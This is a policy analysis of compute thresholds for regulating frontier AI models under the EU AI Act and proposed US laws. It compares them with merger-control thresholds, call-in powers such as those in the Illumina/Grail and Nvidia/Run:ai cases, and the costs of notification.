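The totals are cumulative, and in both forecasts the number of new models grows each year. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning. On Epoch AI's central estimate, about 30 models would exceed the American threshold by the start of 2027, less than two years after that many had exceeded the European one.

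Erben and colleagues' forecast of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is too uncertain to help a regulator plan. It ranges from 25 to 2,007 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. The top of the range looks very unlikely, since Kumar and Manning expected no more than about 300 even by the end of 2028.

None of these forecasts counts exactly what a law would. Both groups relied on a database of notable models, which leaves out many obscure ones. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later variants once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single model, whereas a law could require a separate notification from another company that modifies a model. The forecasts may also include models that the AI Act doesn't cover, since some are for sale only in China and others make video and might not be general-purpose. A regulator with a small staff should still take the trend seriously.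 The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when it was about to gain its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The European argument over 10^25

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower number would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also advised the authority to review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it catches, how much recent models have improved and how quickly training is becoming more efficient.

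By the experts' own reasoning, such advice quickly goes out of date. If the largest runs grow five-fold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold lasts about 17 months. Work on the Joint Research Centre's studies ended in June 2025. If the trend held, the largest runs were about as far above 10^26 by the end of 2026 as they had been above 10^25 then.

France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The French company Mistral, the only European developer on Epoch AI's list, would have gained from the change. Its two models on the list are estimated at 1.1 x 10^25 and 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP, above the present threshold and far below 10^26. Raising the threshold also had support from people with no such commercial interest, including Yoshua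 Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has campaigned for stronger safety rules.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would probably miss some leading models. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 x 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 probably took less, so both would fall below the new threshold. The GPT-4.5 figure is one of the less precise ones and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so GPT-5 might be above 10^26. The Commission could also designate such a model, so a miss would matter less in Europe than in a system that relies on the number alone.

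The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It planned to brief the member states on an update in September 2025. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

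In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus package amended other parts of the AI Act but left the threshold at 10^25. Member states discuss the Act's application in the AI Board, which met again on 18 November. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarises a meeting that included a review of technological developments and mentions no change to the threshold. The next meeting is due in March 2027.

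The delay weakens the legal presumption. In 2023, it was reasonable to guess that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was among the most advanced. That is a poor guess now that the largest known run has used 50 times as much compute. More developers will have good arguments for rebutting the presumption, and reading them will add to the work of the Commission's staff.

The best argument for keeping the threshold unchanged is predictability. A training run usually takes two to six months, and a developer that planned one to stay below the threshold could end up above it if officials lowered it halfway through. An increase doesn't cause this problem, so the argument does little to justify the present delay in raising the threshold.

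### Ways to update the number

The main options differ in who decides, which way the number can move and how long a change takes. The last column of the table assumes that the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year.

| Method | Who decides | Direction | Likely delay | Growth of the largest runs meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Up or down | Three to six months after adoption | 1.5- to 2.2-fold |
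| California's annual review | The legislature, after advice from a state department | Up or down | About a year | 5-fold |
| FRONTIER Act | An official in the Department of Commerce | Up only | Probably six months or more | At least 2.2-fold |
| A set fraction of the largest known run | Nobody, once the rule is in force | Up | None | None |

The Commission's method is the quickest of those that require a decision, but the Commission has shown that a quick procedure doesn't help if officials don't use it.

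California's legislature kept the power to change the number. The California Department of Technology must send it recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department collected comments for the first report until June 2026. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when the evidence behind it would be more than a year old. The law's definition is meant to cover models "at the frontier", so the number needs to rise as training runs grow. An increase in the federal number would probably lead to one in California too, since the department normally has to align with federal definitions.

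The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions no power to lower them. Allowing only increases protects small developers from an official who would like to regulate more of them, and it suits a law about the most advanced models. But the summary also says that the increases should be set to reach developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk". As dangerous abilities take less compute to develop, reaching those developers will require a lower threshold. If a developer could train a model with 10^25 operations in 2028 that gave real help with a biological weapon, the department could not cover it by changing the threshold, and Congress would have to pass a new law.

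A threshold tied to the largest known training run would update without a new decision. For example, it could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising. Erben and colleagues think a regulator should concentrate on a similar number, 10 to 20 models.

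The weakness of a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run is that one company's choices decide who else must notify. Before Grok-3, the largest run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 x 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 x 10^24. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 x 10^26, so its release in February 2025 would have raised the threshold ninefold, to 4.6 x 10^25. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later, with an estimated 3.4 x 10^25, which would have fallen below the new threshold. The same model would have needed notification two weeks earlier, though xAI's decision to build a bigger model did not make Claude any safer.

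A rich company could also deliberately raise the threshold above all its smaller models by training and reporting one enormous model. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might publish or withhold their figures to influence the threshold, and that other developers would find it hard to plan. This kind of threshold also doesn't account for gains in efficiency.

One proposal is to follow the general trend among frontier models instead of the single largest run. The American merger threshold similarly follows the income of the whole economy, which no company can change much. An AI regulator could set next year's threshold at the compute of the tenth-largest model that developers reported this year. On Epoch AI's list of models up to mid-2025, the tenth-largest estimate is 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP with Grok-3 and 3.4 x 10^25 without it, so xAI's huge run would have raised the threshold by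 about 6%. Because the threshold would lag by a year, it would catch more than ten models while training runs were growing. If growth stopped, it would level off, whereas a threshold that rose five-fold every year by law would soon be above every model in existence.

Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that monitors the threshold continuously, though they also recommend two reviews a year. Either arrangement has to give developers notice, which makes the choice between them less important. They suggest publishing the range within which the threshold will probably move, and setting each new threshold high enough to allow for the growth expected before the next review, about a doubling in six months.

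An index can't do the same for a threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger. The regulator would have to know how much compute a dangerous ability now takes, and it can't learn this from filings, because the developers who reach that ability with the least compute are below the threshold and have reported nothing. Erben and colleagues note that measuring efficiency gains through experiments on the largest models is prohibitively expensive, and ask whether the authorities could fund smaller, targeted ones. Until somebody does, a regulator that wanted to lower its threshold would have to choose among estimates of those gains that range from three-fold to 60-fold a year.

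## Call-in powers as a backstop

A regulator can also keep an imperfect threshold and deal individually with some of the cases it misses. Merger authorities do this with a call-in power. When they hear of a worrying deal below the threshold, they can order the companies to notify it. Lawmakers can then set a higher threshold.

The drawback of a call-in power is that companies lose certainty. Under a fixed threshold, a company below it knows it can complete its deal at once without filing. If the authority can also call in deals below the threshold, the company can't be sure until the period for doing so has passed, which can be months after completion. The authority also has to hear of the deal in time, often from a news report or a competitor's complaint. In a case over the American company Illumina's purchase of Grail, European judges had to decide how much uncertainty companies must accept.

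### Illumina and Grail

Illumina makes the leading machines for reading DNA. In September 2020 it agreed to pay $8 billion for Grail, a company it had founded and later spun off, which was developing a blood test to detect many kinds of cancer early. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal was below the EU's thresholds and those of every member state. But companies working on competing tests depended on Illumina's machines, and owning Grail would give Illumina a reason to charge them more or serve them worse.

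The European Commission turned to Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets a member state ask the Commission to examine "any concentration" below the EU thresholds if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in the country that asks. The country must ask within 15 working days of the deal's notification or, if no notification is required, of the day the deal is "made known" to it. Lawmakers wrote the article in 1989 mainly for countries that then had no merger law, such as the Netherlands.

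For years the Commission discouraged countries from asking it to review deals that their own laws did not cover. In September 2020 it announced that it would start accepting these requests, and in March 2021 it published guidance to that effect. The regulation stayed the same, but under the new reading a deal below every threshold in Europe could still be referred to the Commission.

Illumina's deal with Grail was the test case. According to Agence Europe's *Illumina/Grail merger*, the Commission received a complaint and invited national authorities to refer the deal. France did so in March 2021, and Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands, Iceland and Norway joined the request. Illumina sued, but in July 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the referral. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *General Court green lights European Commission's new approach to Article 22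 referrals* (2022), warned that the ruling made the timing and completion of deals less certain.

Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021 without waiting for the judges, while the Commission was still reviewing it. The Commission prohibited the deal in September 2022, fined Illumina €432 million the next year for completing early, and ordered it to give up Grail. The FTC was also fighting the deal in the United States. Illumina separated from Grail in June 2024.

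Ten weeks later, on 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal. The judges thought that the words "any concentration" did not settle the matter, so they looked at the history and purpose of Article 22. They concluded that the article was meant to let countries without merger control refer harmful deals to the Commission, and to spare companies parallel reviews in several countries. They found no sign that lawmakers had meant it to fill gaps in the thresholds.

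The judges also gave great weight to predictability. Thresholds let companies easily work out whether they need approval, from which authority and by when. A company that met no threshold anywhere would lose that assurance if any member state could send its deal to the Commission. The judges reasoned that if turnover thresholds had become a poor guide, the EU's lawmakers could change them, and the regulation contains a simplified procedure for doing so. Member states could also widen the scope of their own merger laws.

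The Commission withdrew its decisions against Illumina, including the fine, and its 2021 guidance. Member states also withdrew their requests for it to review Microsoft/Inflection. The ruling did not address whether Illumina's deal was harmful, and both the Commission and the FTC had thought it was. An authority can therefore be right to worry about a deal and still lose the case after four years because it relied on guidance for a power the law did not give it.

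### National call-in laws

The judges' remark about national laws pointed to another route. A member state may be able to refer a deal to the Commission if its own law lets it review that deal below its usual thresholds. Weil's *Catch me if you can* describes how the Commission quickly began to encourage referral requests of this kind. Several countries already had laws that gave them this power.

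| Country | Conditions for calling in a deal | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The deal meets one of the two national turnover thresholds, or the companies' combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion; concrete risks to competition | Six months after completion |
| Denmark | Combined Danish turnover of at least 50 million kroner (about €7 million); risk that the merger significantly impedes competition | Three months after signing, or in special circumstances six months after completion |
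| Ireland | Possible effect on competition in Ireland; no minimum turnover | 60 working days from the earliest of the announcement, the day the authority learns of the deal, and completion |
| Sweden | Combined Swedish turnover above 1 billion kronor (about €90 million); special reasons | No deadline for the order, but no ban more than two years after completion |
| Lithuania | Probable dominance or significant restriction of competition; no minimum turnover | 12 months after completion |

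All of these laws combine a judgement about competition with a time limit, and some add a minimum turnover. The Danish minimum excludes very small deals, which helps a local business more than a large company. In Italy, any company with more than €5 billion in worldwide sales meets the turnover condition, however small its target, so a call-in depends almost entirely on whether the authority sees a concrete risk to competition.

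Germany's Bundeskartellamt has instead been able, since 2021, to order a company to notify its future purchases in a particular industry. Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law Volume 2026 No. 1* (2026) sets out the conditions. The authority must first study the whole industry and find objective signs that the company's further purchases would significantly impede competition. The company must have more than €50 million of turnover in Germany, and the target more than €1 million. An order lasts three years, and the authority can extend it up to three times.

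The Bundeskartellamt made its first order of this kind in November 2025, against the Rethmann Group, after publishing a study of the waste industry in 2023. Rethmann must notify purchases of companies that collect household waste or process hollow glass, if the target earns more than €100,000 from that work. Such companies are often important in one district but too small for the ordinary test. Van Bael & Bellis consider German merger control more predictable than that of many other member states, because the authority can use this power only at the end of a lengthy procedure. The procedure also makes the power slow to use, and about two years passed between the study and the order. The power suits cases where a company buys small competitors one after another, but it would have been useless against a single unexpected purchase such as Facebook's of WhatsApp.

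### How often authorities use the powers

Authorities have used these powers sparingly. In June 2026, Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, told a conference that nine EU countries had call-in powers and another 12 were due to get them (Boyce, 2026: *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Apart from Italy, he said, nearly all of the nine had called in only one merger. Denmark has had its power since mid-2024, and Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law Volume 2025 No. 9* (2025) records its first use about a year later.

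The numbers may be this low because few deals below the thresholds deserve a review, as sceptics of the enforcement gap have long argued, or because authorities seldom hear of the ones that do. An authority that has to rely on newspapers and complaints will find the deals that competitors dislike, but a competitor that expects to raise its own prices after a merger has no reason to complain.

Ireland is an example of how a backstop can allow higher notification thresholds. Gray said that the country's thresholds were so low that companies notified about 100 mergers in the previous year, many with very little effect on competition. New thresholds from 1 July 2026 were to remove about half of those filings. He called the combination of higher thresholds and call-in powers "pro-business". If the Irish authority continues to call in a deal only every few years, about 50 companies a year will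 avoid filing, while perhaps one company every few years will have to file unexpectedly.

Other countries are still deciding whether to adopt call-in powers. Chambers reports that the Netherlands published a draft law in March 2025 and that Belgium said it intended to follow. A Czech proposal lapsed before the 2025 elections. The French authority consulted on three options: a call-in power, a duty to notify for companies with great market power, and reliance on the ban on abusing a dominant position. Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, publicly discussed replacing Germany's price test with a call-in power because he was unhappy with the uncertainty about "substantial operations", but the German government's 2026 bill keeps the price test.

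### Nvidia and Run:ai

The Italian route soon led to another court case. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides work among the kind of chips Nvidia sells. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the deal met neither the EU's thresholds nor Italy's ordinary ones. The Italian authority called it in and then referred it to the Commission under Article 22. The Commission accepted the referral at the end of October and cleared the deal in December. It found no competition concerns in Europe, according to EU Reporter.

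Nvidia had the outcome it wanted but went to the General Court to contest the Commission's right to review the deal. In its application, summarised on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Nvidia objects that Italy used "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". At the hearing in March 2026, it called the referral another "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers without legislation, according to Boyce (2026), *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*. It also complained that the practice affects all its deals. Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, supports Nvidia, while nine European countries, including Italy and France, support the Commission. The case was undecided as of June 2026.

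Both sides can rely on the Illumina judgment. Its wording favors the Commission, because the Court of Justice objected to referrals from countries that could not review the deal themselves, and Italy could review this one. The court's reasoning gives Nvidia a good argument. If the law must let companies work out easily whether they need approval, it makes little difference to them whether an unforeseeable review begins with the Commission or with Italy's competition authority. The law firm Crowell & Moring raised this doubt early, in *The EU Court of Justice's judgment in Illumina/Grail*.

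The EU judges may avoid the question. They asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts, according to Boyce's *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* (2026), and those courts would be the natural place to argue that Italy's law is too vague.

If the Commission lost, national authorities would keep their call-in powers but could no longer use them to refer deals to the Commission. Gray expected a "huge headache", with several national authorities reviewing the same deal at different times. Companies would face the same uncertainty in more countries, so a win for Nvidia might not make large international deals more predictable.

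Referrals remain legally safe when Article 22 serves its original purpose of letting member states without merger control refer deals to the Commission. In July 2025 the General Court upheld a referral from Luxembourg, the only such state, of the brewer Brasserie Nationale's purchase of the drinks distributor Boissons Heintz. Arendt's *General Court clarifies conditions under which mergers below EU thresholds may be* notes that the dispute was partly about when the 15 working days begin. The Commission had approved the deal only after the companies agreed to sell part of the business, so this referral, unlike the one for Run:ai, was not a false alarm.

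### Review after the deal

National authorities may also apply the ban on abusing a dominant position to a merger below the thresholds that escaped merger control. The Court of Justice ruled this in March 2023 in Towercast, a French case. TDF, the leading French operator of television transmission towers, had bought a smaller competitor, Itas, and another competitor, Towercast, had complained.

This route needs no call-in law, but it covers few deals. The buyer must already be dominant, and the authority must show that the purchase leaves only competitors whose behavior depends on the buyer, not just that it strengthens the buyer. A company that is not yet dominant can therefore buy its most promising competitor without breaching this rule.

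Results so far are mixed. Chambers describes the case of Doctolib, a French website for booking medical appointments, which bought its competitor MonDocteur in 2018. In 2025 the French authority fined Doctolib about €4.6 million for other conduct but only €50,000 for the purchase, because the law had been so unclear when it took place. An investigation in Belgium had a more useful result, with the telecoms company Proximus selling the assets of the internet provider EDPnet to a competitor.

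Seven years is a long time to wait for a ruling on a merger, and Crowell & Moring also consider such a review very time-consuming. A wait that long would be worse for an AI model with published weights, because nobody can recall them.

The EU has not changed its own thresholds in response to any of this. The Commission presented new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, as Cuomo (2026) reported in *Dall'UE nuove linee guida sulle fusioni tra imprese*, but such guidelines only explain how it judges a merger once it has the power to review it. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers wrote that the draft gave more weight to a merger's benefits. Only the EU's lawmakers can change which deals the Commission may review, so at the end of 2026 small deals still reach it through national laws, and Nvidia's unresolved case could still affect that route.

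### Designating an AI model

The AI Act also has a backstop: the European Commission can classify a GPAI model as having systemic risk even if its developer has not submitted a notification. Article 52, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides two routes for doing so.

One power lets the Commission designate a model with systemic risk if it becomes aware that the developer should have reported the model but did not. This covers both breaches and honest mistakes in counting compute.

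The other route resembles a true call-in power. The Commission may designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, even if the model falls below the compute threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts. This power may matter more than lawmakers expected, because until the Commission adopts benchmarks, designation is the only way to bring a capable model trained with less compute than the threshold into the category.

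Annex XIII contains seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evidence of ability, including autonomy and access to tools
- impact on the EU market through the model's reach, which the Act presumes once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU
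- the number of registered end users

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets the panel's rules. The panel may have up to 60 members, who serve for two years and may not work for a developer of general-purpose models. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must support it, which means 31 votes if every seat is filled. The AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, has two weeks from a complete alert to decide whether to act. A third of the members must agree before the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

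The AI Office must decide within those two weeks whether to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures, but the regulation sets no deadline for deciding on a designation.

The majority vote also makes the alert slow when a danger is developing quickly. If three members of the panel find that a small new model is very good at breaking into networks, they have to persuade 28 colleagues, many of them experts in other fields, before the alert goes out. They could tell the AI Office informally the same afternoon, and it could act on its own initiative, so the formal alert is probably more useful for putting pressure on a reluctant Commission than for responding quickly.

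A designated developer may ask for reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission was wrong from the start, the developer has no new reason to offer and would have to go to the EU courts. At the recent growth rate, the largest training runs more than double in size in six months, so developers may come to argue most often that other models have overtaken theirs.

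There is no evidence yet of how any of this works in practice. Some websites claim that the Commission has already designated models or published the list of notified ones that Article 52(6) requires. Its own announcement of the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions neither. This does not rule out a designation, since the announcement was not a full list of the Commission's actions, but it would probably have mentioned a first use of the power. According to the announcement, the panel had 60 members and had only recently held its first meeting.

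### Emergency orders in the United States

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a strong discretionary power that is easy to mistake for a call-in power. The Secretary could suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A summary by Rep. Trahan's office defines such a risk partly by scale, as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

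A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

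Emergency orders would restrict a model, while designation under the AI Act brings one under supervision. The difference matters most below the compute threshold, because an emergency order could apply only to a frontier model. If a model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations, half the bill's threshold, turned out to be extremely good at designing pathogens, the Secretary could not use this power, and the summary mentions no way to add a single model to the law's coverage. The order therefore cannot serve as a backstop for models that the threshold misses.

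The bill would provide one source of warning that merger authorities lack. A very large developer's licensed outside assessor would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But this requirement covers only developers that have already passed every threshold in the bill.

American drafters also thought harder than European ones about limits on discretion. Their orders expire automatically, while a European designation lasts until the Commission withdraws it. The difference makes sense if an order stops a product from being sold and a designation does not, but a developer wrongly kept in the European category for two years will pay for evaluations the whole time.

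### What makes discretion tolerable

The merger cases support several conditions for a call-in power. The Illumina judgment supports requiring a clear basis in legislation, since guidance could not supply one. Nvidia's complaint about "loosely defined" powers is a reason to publish criteria, though the judges have yet to say how precise they must be. The argument in Luxembourg over when the 15 days began shows that a deadline helps only if everyone can tell when it starts. Grail had no sales in Europe, which is a reason to require a local nexus, so that companies are protected when their deals have nothing to do with the country.

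A company also needs a way to ask in advance. Under Germany's price test, informal enquiries settled many of the early cases without a filing. A short answer to such an enquiry removes most of the uncertainty with very little work. The table applies these conditions to designation under Annex XIII.

| Condition | Does designation meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in legislation | Yes | Articles 51 and 52 give the power expressly |
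| Published criteria | Partly | Seven criteria, but no weights and only one figure |
| Deadline | No | The Commission may designate at any time |
| Local nexus | Mostly | The risk must significantly affect the EU market |
| Way to ask in advance | No | Article 52 offers a rebuttal to developers above the threshold and a reassessment after designation |

DeepSeek's V3 model shows how much the criteria leave to an official's judgment. It had more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but used only a small part of them for each token. It was trained on a huge dataset with compute well below the threshold, and its benchmark results were among the best of their time. Anyone can download it without registering, so a count of registered users would miss many users. An official could defend a decision either way, and DeepSeek could not have predicted the outcome.

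More precise criteria would help, but they could also make the call-in power less able to catch cases the drafters did not foresee, which is its purpose. If every item in Annex XIII had a number beside it, the annex would become a second threshold and miss the same kinds of models as the first. The Commission could instead publish examples of past models it would have designated and explain why, as the German and Austrian authorities did for domestic operations in their joint guidance. It could also give its reasons whenever it decides not to designate a model after an alert.

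The missing deadline is easier to defend. A merger authority needs one because undoing a completed merger is costly and painful, and the companies need to get on with combining their businesses. Designation only adds duties from that day on, and it may take months after a model's release for people to discover what it can do. A limit of six months after release, modelled on Italy's rule for completed mergers, would be too short for an open model that outsiders keep improving.

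The lack of a way to ask in advance is harder to justify, because one would be simple to provide. A developer planning a model at 8 x 10^24 FLOP could describe it to the AI Office and ask whether designation was likely. The answer could not bind the Commission permanently, since the finished model might perform unexpectedly, but it could stand until the developer had test results that clearly differed from its forecast. The regulator would also learn about models below the threshold from their developers.

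### Does discretion deter investment?

Investors in start-ups often get their money back by selling to a larger company. If an authority may call in any such sale, a buyer will offer less, or insist on the right to walk away, and the investor will put less money into the next start-up. Nvidia makes a version of this argument when it claims that the uncertainty affects all its deals, and so does Van Bael & Bellis when it warns that companies now have to look beyond the filing thresholds to judge whether a deal will close.

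The cost depends on how likely a call-in is. Suppose an investor expects to sell a start-up for 100, and a call-in would cost 20 through delay, legal fees and the chance of losing the sale. If one sale in 500 leads to a call-in, the expected loss is 0.04, too little for an investor to notice. If the likely buyer is a dominant company and the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 2. Reported use of the powers puts most companies much closer to the first case. But dominant companies would often pay the most, so the average understates the problem for a start-up built to be sold to Nvidia or Google.

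The reply is that those purchases are the most likely to remove a future competitor, and that everybody else gains if lawmakers raise the ordinary thresholds at the same time, as Ireland did. I find it convincing for Ireland, but less so for a country that adds a call-in power without raising its thresholds.

For AI, any discouragement would fall on developers rather than on investors waiting for a sale. A small company that trains an efficient model could face evaluations and security duties it had not budgeted for, and might keep the model out of Europe to avoid them. Designation has no standstill, so the company could at least keep selling the model while it contested the decision.

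Discretion could also greatly reduce the burden on small developers. Epoch AI estimates that two of Mistral's models are above the current threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and relied on designation for the exceptions, Mistral would have no automatic duty to notify either model, and would face the heavier duties only if officials could explain why a particular model was dangerous. But if the Commission raised the threshold and then never designated any models, capable models trained with little compute would go unreported.

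## What notification costs companies and regulators

Whether a regulator can sustain a low notification threshold depends largely on what each false alarm costs. Merger authorities have decades of figures on that cost, but AI regulators have almost none.

### The price of a merger filing

| | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Year to September 2025 | Typical recent year | Year to June 2026 |
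| Deals notified | 2,006 | 300 to 400 | 158, plus 286 requests for a waiver |
| In-depth reviews | 41 (2.1%) | About 10 (2% to 3%) | 6 (under 2% of all decisions) |
| First-stage wait | 30 days | 25 working days | 20 business days on average |

The American figures come from the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, which the FTC prepares with the Department of Justice (DOJ). Buyer and seller usually file separately, so the 2,006 deals produced 3,851 filings. The two agencies opened an initial investigation into about one deal in ten. In 41 cases they issued a "second request", a demand for more documents that starts an in-depth review.

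The government estimates that the standard American form takes 37 hours to complete and values an hour of executives' and lawyers' time at $583. That comes to about $21,600 per filing, $43,000 for a deal's two filings and $83 million a year. The deals themselves were worth $2.5 trillion. The buyer also pays a fee, which in 2025 ranged from $30,000 for the smallest deals to $2.39 million for the largest.

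The report counts 542 notified deals worth less than $300 million, 28% of the total, and only 4 of these led to a second request. A $300 million threshold would have saved the companies in the other 538 deals about $23 million in paperwork, but the agencies would have missed the 4 they wanted to examine closely. If paperwork is the only saving, the higher threshold would be better only if those 4 deals did less than about $5.8 million of harm on average. A merger that raised prices by 1% in a market with annual sales of $600 million would do about that much harm in a year.

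This comparison counts every deal that receives a second request as harmful, which exaggerates the benefit of the low threshold. It also leaves out the cost of waiting, which may well be larger than the cost of filing the form.

### The cost of waiting

American companies normally have to wait 30 days after filing before they can complete a deal. If regulators ask for more documents, known as a second request, the wait usually lasts until 30 days after both companies have supplied them. Meanwhile, the companies have to keep running as separate businesses. In one case, three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over much of the target's daily operations before the waiting period ended.

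If a merger would save the companies $24 million a year, each month of delay costs them $2 million, nearly 50 times as much as the two filings. Most deals save far less, but waiting can still easily cost more than filing. If waiting cost each of the 542 smaller deals $200,000, the harm needed to justify the low threshold would rise from $5.8 million to about $33 million per missed deal.

Regulators can shorten the wait without changing the trigger. American companies may ask the agencies to end the waiting period early, and in 2020 the agencies granted 76% of requests. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and later resumed it, but granted only 29% of requests in 2025. That left 646 deals waiting despite such requests, although the agencies opened investigations into fewer than 200 deals that year.

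In-depth reviews take much longer. Australia's competition authority took nearly eight months to approve a merger between the petrol retailers Ampol and EG Australia, on condition that Ampol sold 41 sites. American authorities are trying to shorten such reviews. Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* describes a targeted second request, which the Department of Justice introduced in 2026.

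### The longer American form

The FTC tried to make each notification more useful by asking for more information. From February 2025, the required form took companies an average of 105 hours to complete, up from 37. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) lists the new requirements, including details of products still in development and of each company's acquisitions over the previous five years. Both would have helped the agencies spot purchases of future rivals.

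A year later, in February 2026, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the new form in *Chamber of Commerce v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The law lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger, and the judge read this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. The government estimated that the extra 68 hours would cost $39,644 per filing and about $139 million a year in total. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that brought the case with others, thought the official estimates were far too low. For an earlier, broader version of the form, it had estimated about 242 extra hours, compared with the government's 107.

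The judge found very little benefit in the new form. The FTC's lawyers could not name one illegal merger since 1978 that the old form had missed and the new one would have caught. They relied on a study of hospital mergers that went ahead and led to higher prices, but the agencies had issued second requests in those cases, so the old form had already alerted them. The judge also pointed out that about 92% of notified deals led to no investigation, so nearly all the extra work would fall on companies whose forms the agencies hardly needed.

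The FTC called the demand for an example "an insanely lofty standard". It had a point, because an agency that clears a harmful merger for lack of information may never learn that it did so. But the FTC had also claimed that a comparison of its past cases turned up information that would have changed its decisions, and it gave no details of any case. An American AI regulator that had to meet the same legal test would be in an even weaker position, because it would have no past cases to search.

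The new form was in use for too short a time to show whether it helped. A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return* found no rise in investigations or second requests in the year to September 2025. However, the form applied for less than eight months of that year, the agencies had new leaders, and the share of deals with a second request had ranged from 1.6% to 3.0% over the previous decade. The companies' reaction is clearer evidence, as they notified 213 deals in February 2025, when the form changed, and 75 in March.

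Companies can use the old form again. Mondaq's *HSR update old shorter form likely in use through at least 2026* (2026) reports that the agencies have appealed, but that they asked the appeals court to pause the case until 31 December 2026 and said they aimed to propose a new rule by then.

### Short forms, exemptions and early talks

The European Commission asks for less information about deals that are unlikely to harm competition. Companies whose businesses do not overlap, or whose combined market shares are small, can use a simplified procedure with a much shorter form, as about three quarters of notified deals do. The trigger still covers the same deals, but notifying a harmless one typically costs less. Companies have to work out their market shares to qualify, but only after they know that they must file.

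The United Kingdom instead exempts some deals completely. Since January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has not been able to use the share-of-supply test if each company has UK turnover of £10 million or less. Two such companies together sell at most £20 million a year in the UK, so even if they merged into a monopoly and raised prices by 10%, their customers would pay at most about £2 million more a year. The exemption does not bring back the WhatsApp problem, because a large buyer's own turnover is above £10 million, however small its target.

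Early talks with the regulator less clearly reduce the burden. They let officials say what they need and can prevent an incomplete filing, but they take place before the official clock starts, so a regulator can meet its deadlines while companies wait just as long overall.

### Australia's first year

Australia has recently tested these tools on a large scale. Until the end of 2025, companies notified the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) voluntarily. Since 1 January 2026, they have had to notify any deal above set thresholds and wait for approval. A company with an obviously harmless deal can ask for a waiver of the full notification.

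The Australian government underestimated the demand for waivers. *Australia's new merger control regime* (2026), by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, reports that the Treasury expected about 50 applications in the first six months. The ACCC received 286, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC publishes FY25/26 data on the new merger control regime*. Corrs estimated in the spring that the ACCC would receive about 700 notifications in 2026, against a Treasury forecast of 300 to 500.

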